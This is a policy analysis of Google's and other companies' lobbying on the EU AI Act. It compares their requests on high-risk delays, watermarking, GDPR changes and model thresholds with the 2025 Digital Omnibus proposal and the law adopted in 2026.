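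Meta argued more broadly that the EU should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models. That approach works for a hiring tool, which an identifiable company sells for a known purpose, but it works badly when someone asks a general chatbot for help with a biological weapon. No Annex III category covers that conversation, so without the chapter on models, the Act would not require anyone to test for the danger beforehand.

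Google asked for a higher threshold within the chapter but did not ask for the chapter to be removed. This is consistent with the two companies' decisions in the summer, when Google signed the Code and Meta refused to.

### The weight of privacy law

Google's paper devotes about two and a half pages and five numbered requests to the AI Act, and nearly six pages and eleven requests to privacy and data law. The rest covers cybersecurity, digital identity, competition, online content and laws the Commission had not yet proposed.

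Several of the privacy requests concern AI directly. Google wanted the EU to confirm in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, that training on publicly available personal data can be a "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require consent. It also wanted the GDPR to recognise developing general-purpose models as scientific research, for which companies could process sensitive data. The research request could matter more to Google than the bias request under the AI Act, because it would cover developing a model and not only correcting its biases.

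Google's preferred change to the cookie rules was to delete Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent before a company stores or reads information on someone's device. Google blamed the article for "consent fatigue", while EDRi attributed the fatigue to manipulative banners and proposed binding browser signals that would let people refuse tracking once for all websites. The signals would remove most of the banners while keeping the right to refuse in advance, so the fatigue alone doesn't justify deleting the article.

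A two-page German cover note, *Regulatorische Hürden und Wirtschaftliche Rahmenbedingungen*, which Google sent to the Bundestag with the submission, also indicates the company's priorities. Introducing the Digital Omnibus, Google said it would make just one point, that the EU's digital laws, above all the GDPR, often slow down AI developers. It then asked for changes to the GDPR and the ePrivacy rules, and did not mention the AI Act in the note. The note is limited evidence because Google wrote it for a particular politician, using an informal form of address and mentioning the politician's expertise in energy. Other recipients may have received a different emphasis. But Google's 36-page paper to the German digital ministry in August had also sought changes to the GDPR, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl.

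No public data show how much Google spent on lobbying over the AI Act alone. In Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), Google Germany reported lobbying costs of €1,290,001 to €1,300,000 for 2025, staffing equivalent to 3.78 full-time employees, and nine named lobbyists. These totals cover only its lobbying of the German parliament and government, but they include every subject it lobbied on, from data-centre energy rules to a proposed levy on online platforms.

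## The Digital Omnibus: Google's requests compared with the proposal and the law

On 19 November 2025, five weeks after its call for evidence closed, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. The proposal would postpone the high-risk duties, but the length of the delay would depend on a later decision by the Commission.

### How the proposed delay worked

According to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the Commission would first have to confirm that harmonised standards, or other tools for complying with the high-risk rules, were available. The duties would then start six months later for Annex III systems and 12 months later for Annex I systems. Even without those tools, the duties would start at the latest on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

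Two invented decision dates show how each route would have worked:

| Commission confirms the tools on | Annex III duties start | Annex I duties start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 February 2027 | 1 August 2027 (six months later) | 1 February 2028 (12 months later) |
| 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |

With the February decision, a company selling CV-sorting software would have the full six months to prepare, and the maker of a surgical robot would have a year. With the September decision, the software company's six months would run to March 2028, but the backstop would apply first, leaving it only three months with the finished tools. The robot maker would have eleven months.

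The Commission's decision could therefore make the duties apply earlier than the backstop dates, but not later. For Annex III, it would have changed the date only if it came before 2 June 2027. CEN and CENELEC were not expected to finish several of the standards until April 2027, and the Commission would still have had to review them. That left little time for a decision that would change the Annex III date, unless the Commission relied on guidelines instead of standards.

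### What Parliament and the Council changed

Negotiators dropped the mechanism. The adopted regulation starts the Annex III duties on 2 December 2027 and the Annex I duties on 2 August 2028, whether or not the standards are ready. These are the latest dates the proposal allowed, so companies got the longest delay the Commission had offered, 16 months for Annex III and 12 for Annex I.

Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they don't resolve one of the worries Dariusz Standerski raised in 2025, that companies could be in the same position when the extra time runs out. Under the preamble, the Commission should have the supporting material ready "in due time", but the new dates don't move if the material is late.

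The delay also gives companies more time to bring high-risk systems to market under a lasting exception. If a company lawfully sells one unit before the high-risk duties start, it can keep selling units of the same type and model after that date without meeting those duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The original Act already had this grace period for older systems, and the new preamble confirms that it covers later units of the same model. The exception probably helps less with software that changes often than with machines that stay the same for years.

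Negotiators had little time. The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament on 26 March. Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April, but according to Mondaq's legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), disagreement over the products in Annex I delayed it. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that by 13 May the Council had promised in writing to accept the agreed text. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June.

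The EU published the law on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That was six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

The Annex I dispute ended with a concession to machinery makers. The AI Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, such as medical devices and toys, the Commission can lift individual AI Act duties where product law already gives at least the same protection.

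Parliament and the Council also reversed or softened several of the Commission's ideas:

- **Registration.** The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register Annex III systems that they had judged not to be high-risk. The law keeps the requirement but asks for less information.
- **AI literacy.** The Commission wanted to replace companies' duty to train staff with a duty on governments to promote training. Under the law, companies must still take measures to support literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.
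- **New bans.** The law prohibits AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers general image generators too, if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Google, which offers image generators, therefore has a new duty.

Another change affects who supervises Google. The AI Office already supervised systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. It now also supervises systems built on a model from another company in the same group, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, such as YouTube and Google Search. National authorities still supervise some areas, such as law enforcement and financial institutions. This change was not one of Google's five requests, but it partly meets Meta's request for fewer authorities.

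### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The rules for general-purpose models do, and the AI Office can now enforce them. Older models have until 2027 to comply.

Most of Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned, including the duties to disclose deepfakes and to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot. Providers of generative systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output in a machine-readable format. The two new bans also began to apply on 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

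### Google's five requests

| Google's request, October 2025 | Proposal, November 2025 | Adopted law, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 operations | Not met (Article 51 unchanged) | Not met (Article 51 unchanged) |
| Apply Article 50 at least six months after the final transparency code | Partly met: six extra months, only for marking and only for existing systems (Article 50(2)) | Partly met: four extra months, with the same limits (Article 50(2)) |
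| Limit copyright duties to acts that EU copyright law governs | Not met (Article 53 unchanged) | Not met (Article 53 unchanged) |
| Publish the high-risk guidelines early "and/or defer the deadline" | Met: later start (Article 113) | Met: later start on fixed dates (Article 113) |
| Allow sensitive data to be used against bias in all systems and models | Met (new Article 4a) | Met, with strict conditions (new Article 4a) |

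Both failed requests concern general-purpose models, where the Act affects Google most directly. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, so leaving it out of the omnibus was not necessarily a refusal. The copyright request is different, because the omnibus was an obvious opportunity to limit the copyright duty's reach outside the EU.

Google's request to delay the rules on high-risk systems was easy to meet, because Google had not specified how long the delay should be. Google was less successful on the details of who decides which systems are high-risk. The law does not presume that a provider's own assessment is correct, and authorities can ask to see it.

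For Article 50, the comparison depends on when a system was launched. With a final code in early July 2026, Google's formula would have postponed the article to early January 2027. The proposal would have given existing systems until 2 February 2027, slightly later than Google wanted, while the law gave them until 2 December 2026, about a month earlier than Google wanted. Systems launched after 2 August 2026 got no extra time under either text.

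The bias request succeeded most clearly. The law extends the permission together with all the safeguards that already covered high-risk systems. One safeguard bars developers from giving other parties access to the data, so a model developer could not pass it to a customer for the customer's own checks. The final text also restores "strict necessity" as the test for using the data, as the Standing Committee of European Doctors had wanted.

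### CCIA Europe's paper and Google's own filings

In October 2025, CCIA Europe wanted the duties to start at least 12 months after the supporting documents were ready. Its January 2026 response to the proposal, *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe*, asked for fixed dates instead and called the Commission's mechanism "complex and arbitrary". The change makes sense because the mechanism allowed six months, half of what CCIA Europe had wanted, and a decision by the Commission could only shorten the delay.

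CCIA Europe got the fixed dates it wanted, but much less of what it wanted on Article 50. It asked for a 12-month grace period for both marking AI content and disclosing deepfakes, covering new systems as well as existing ones. Parliament and the Council cut the Commission's proposed six months to four and did not widen its scope. CCIA Europe also wanted to postpone the marking of AI-generated text until effective methods existed, and to extend the relief for smaller companies to companies of every size. The law limited that relief to small and medium-sized companies and the next size up.

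Google's filings in Germany had a different focus from the association's requests. On 1 April 2026, Google sent a two-page letter to members of the Bundestag, the chancellery and the digital ministry. Its main request on the omnibus was to delete Article 88b, which the companion proposal on data and privacy would add to the GDPR. The article would let people set their consent preferences once in their browser. EDRi had proposed something similar.

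Google argued, along with German publishers, retailers and advertisers, that browser makers should not control consent to personalised services. Google makes Chrome, the most widely used browser, but its advertising business probably explains its position, since people who can refuse tracking on all websites at once may well refuse more often. Google also suggested exempting more kinds of low-risk data processing from the consent requirement.

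The letter's section on the AI Act is a single sentence referring to Google's 29-page response to the second draft of the transparency code. In that response, Google asked for a less demanding code but not a later date. It objected mainly to a requirement for at least two layers of marking, such as metadata attached to a file plus an invisible watermark in the content. Google argued that one layer should be enough because Article 50 requires only "a machine-readable format".

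That is a reasonable reading of those words, but the Act also requires marking to be as robust as is technically feasible. Metadata is easy to lose when someone takes a screenshot or converts a file. Google itself, while objecting to a third kind of mark, described the invisible watermark as a backup in case someone strips out the metadata. This is a good reason to have two layers of marking, at least for images and video.

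Google also objected to a duty to offer free public detection tools, because attackers could use them to test ways of removing a watermark. It warned against putting interoperability ahead of security, since closed techniques are harder to reverse-engineer. The security concern is plausible, but it weakens the case for the six months Google had wanted in October, because engineers have much less need to wait if each company can choose its own method than if the code will impose a common format.

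Google takes no position on the high-risk delay in either document. The Lobbyregister lists two more Google papers on the omnibus, six pages in total, which went to the chancellery and four ministries on 1 May 2026. Google may have addressed the delay in those. A "non-paper" (an informal policy document) in Estonian government records contains requests similar to Google's, but its authorship is unconfirmed, so it is not good evidence of what Google wanted. Google's only known request for a high-risk delay in its own name is a few words in its October submission.

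### Did Big Tech win the delay?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue that large technology companies shaped the EU's retreat. They have some evidence for this on the high-risk delay. CCIA and DigitalEurope both asked for a postponement before the Commission proposed one, and the law has the fixed dates that CCIA Europe wanted. But those dates came from the Commission, and CCIA Europe endorsed them two months later.

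Late standards explain much of the delay, including its length. Under the original schedule, companies would have had the standards by 30 April 2025, 15 months before the Annex III duties began. If the standards are ready at the end of 2026, companies will have 11 months with them before the new date. They will have less than eight months with any standards that arrive in April 2027. Even after a 16-month delay, companies will have less time with the standards than the EU originally planned. I would expect a timetable dictated by technology companies to give them more time.

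Governments and European companies also pushed for simpler rules or a delay. Poland had raised the idea of a delay in June 2025, and Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and others had asked in July for a two-year delay. In October the EU's heads of state and government called for "ambitious simplification packages", including on digital rules. Niestadt reports that two telecoms associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, found the proposed delay too short and wanted a full year after the standards were in place. SME United, which represents small businesses, also wanted the start date to depend on the standards.

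During the negotiations, lawmakers added a machinery exemption that was not in the Commission's proposal, after business associations jointly appealed in March for product-safety laws to deal with AI in their sectors. Over the same months, the large technology companies' association saw the grace period for marking get shorter.

Late standards made a delay attractive, but the EU could have kept the August 2026 date and let companies rely on guidelines, or postponed only the fines. Corporate lobbying probably made those options less likely. So many kinds of company applied pressure, though, that the delay would very likely have happened without the large American ones.

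### Simplification or deregulation

The Commission told its critics that simplification is not deregulation. It said it had not carried out a separate impact assessment because the amendments were technical.

The lack of an impact assessment was hard to defend for the original proposal. The Commission estimated that the changes to the AI Act would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, more than half of it (€222.75 million) from ending companies' AI literacy duty. Removing a duty on that scale is a policy choice, and EU guidance requires an impact assessment when the Commission has a choice between policy options. In September 2025, Parliament had asked for impact assessments of all legislative proposals, but it passed this proposal without one.

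The consumer federation BEUC argued that the proposal went far beyond targeted changes. It objected to the delay, the loss of companies' registration and literacy duties, the relief for mid-sized companies and the wider use of sensitive data. The EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim but opposed the changes to registration and literacy. The final law addressed much of this criticism. It kept weaker versions of both duties for companies and allowed the wider use of sensitive data only under strict conditions.

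For Annex III systems, the Commission's answer fits the adopted law fairly well, because the main requirements will be much the same in December 2027 as they would have been in August 2026. But people lose the protection of those requirements in the meantime. If a biased CV-sorting tool rejects a job applicant in early 2027, the applicant can still rely on discrimination and privacy law, but the tool's provider will not yet have to meet the Act's rules on data quality or human oversight.

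The delay is also broader than the late standards justify. It covers the duties of deployers as well as providers, including an employer's duty to inform workers before using a high-risk system on them, which doesn't require a technical standard. The EU could have let such duties begin in August 2026 and postponed only the ones that depend on the standards.
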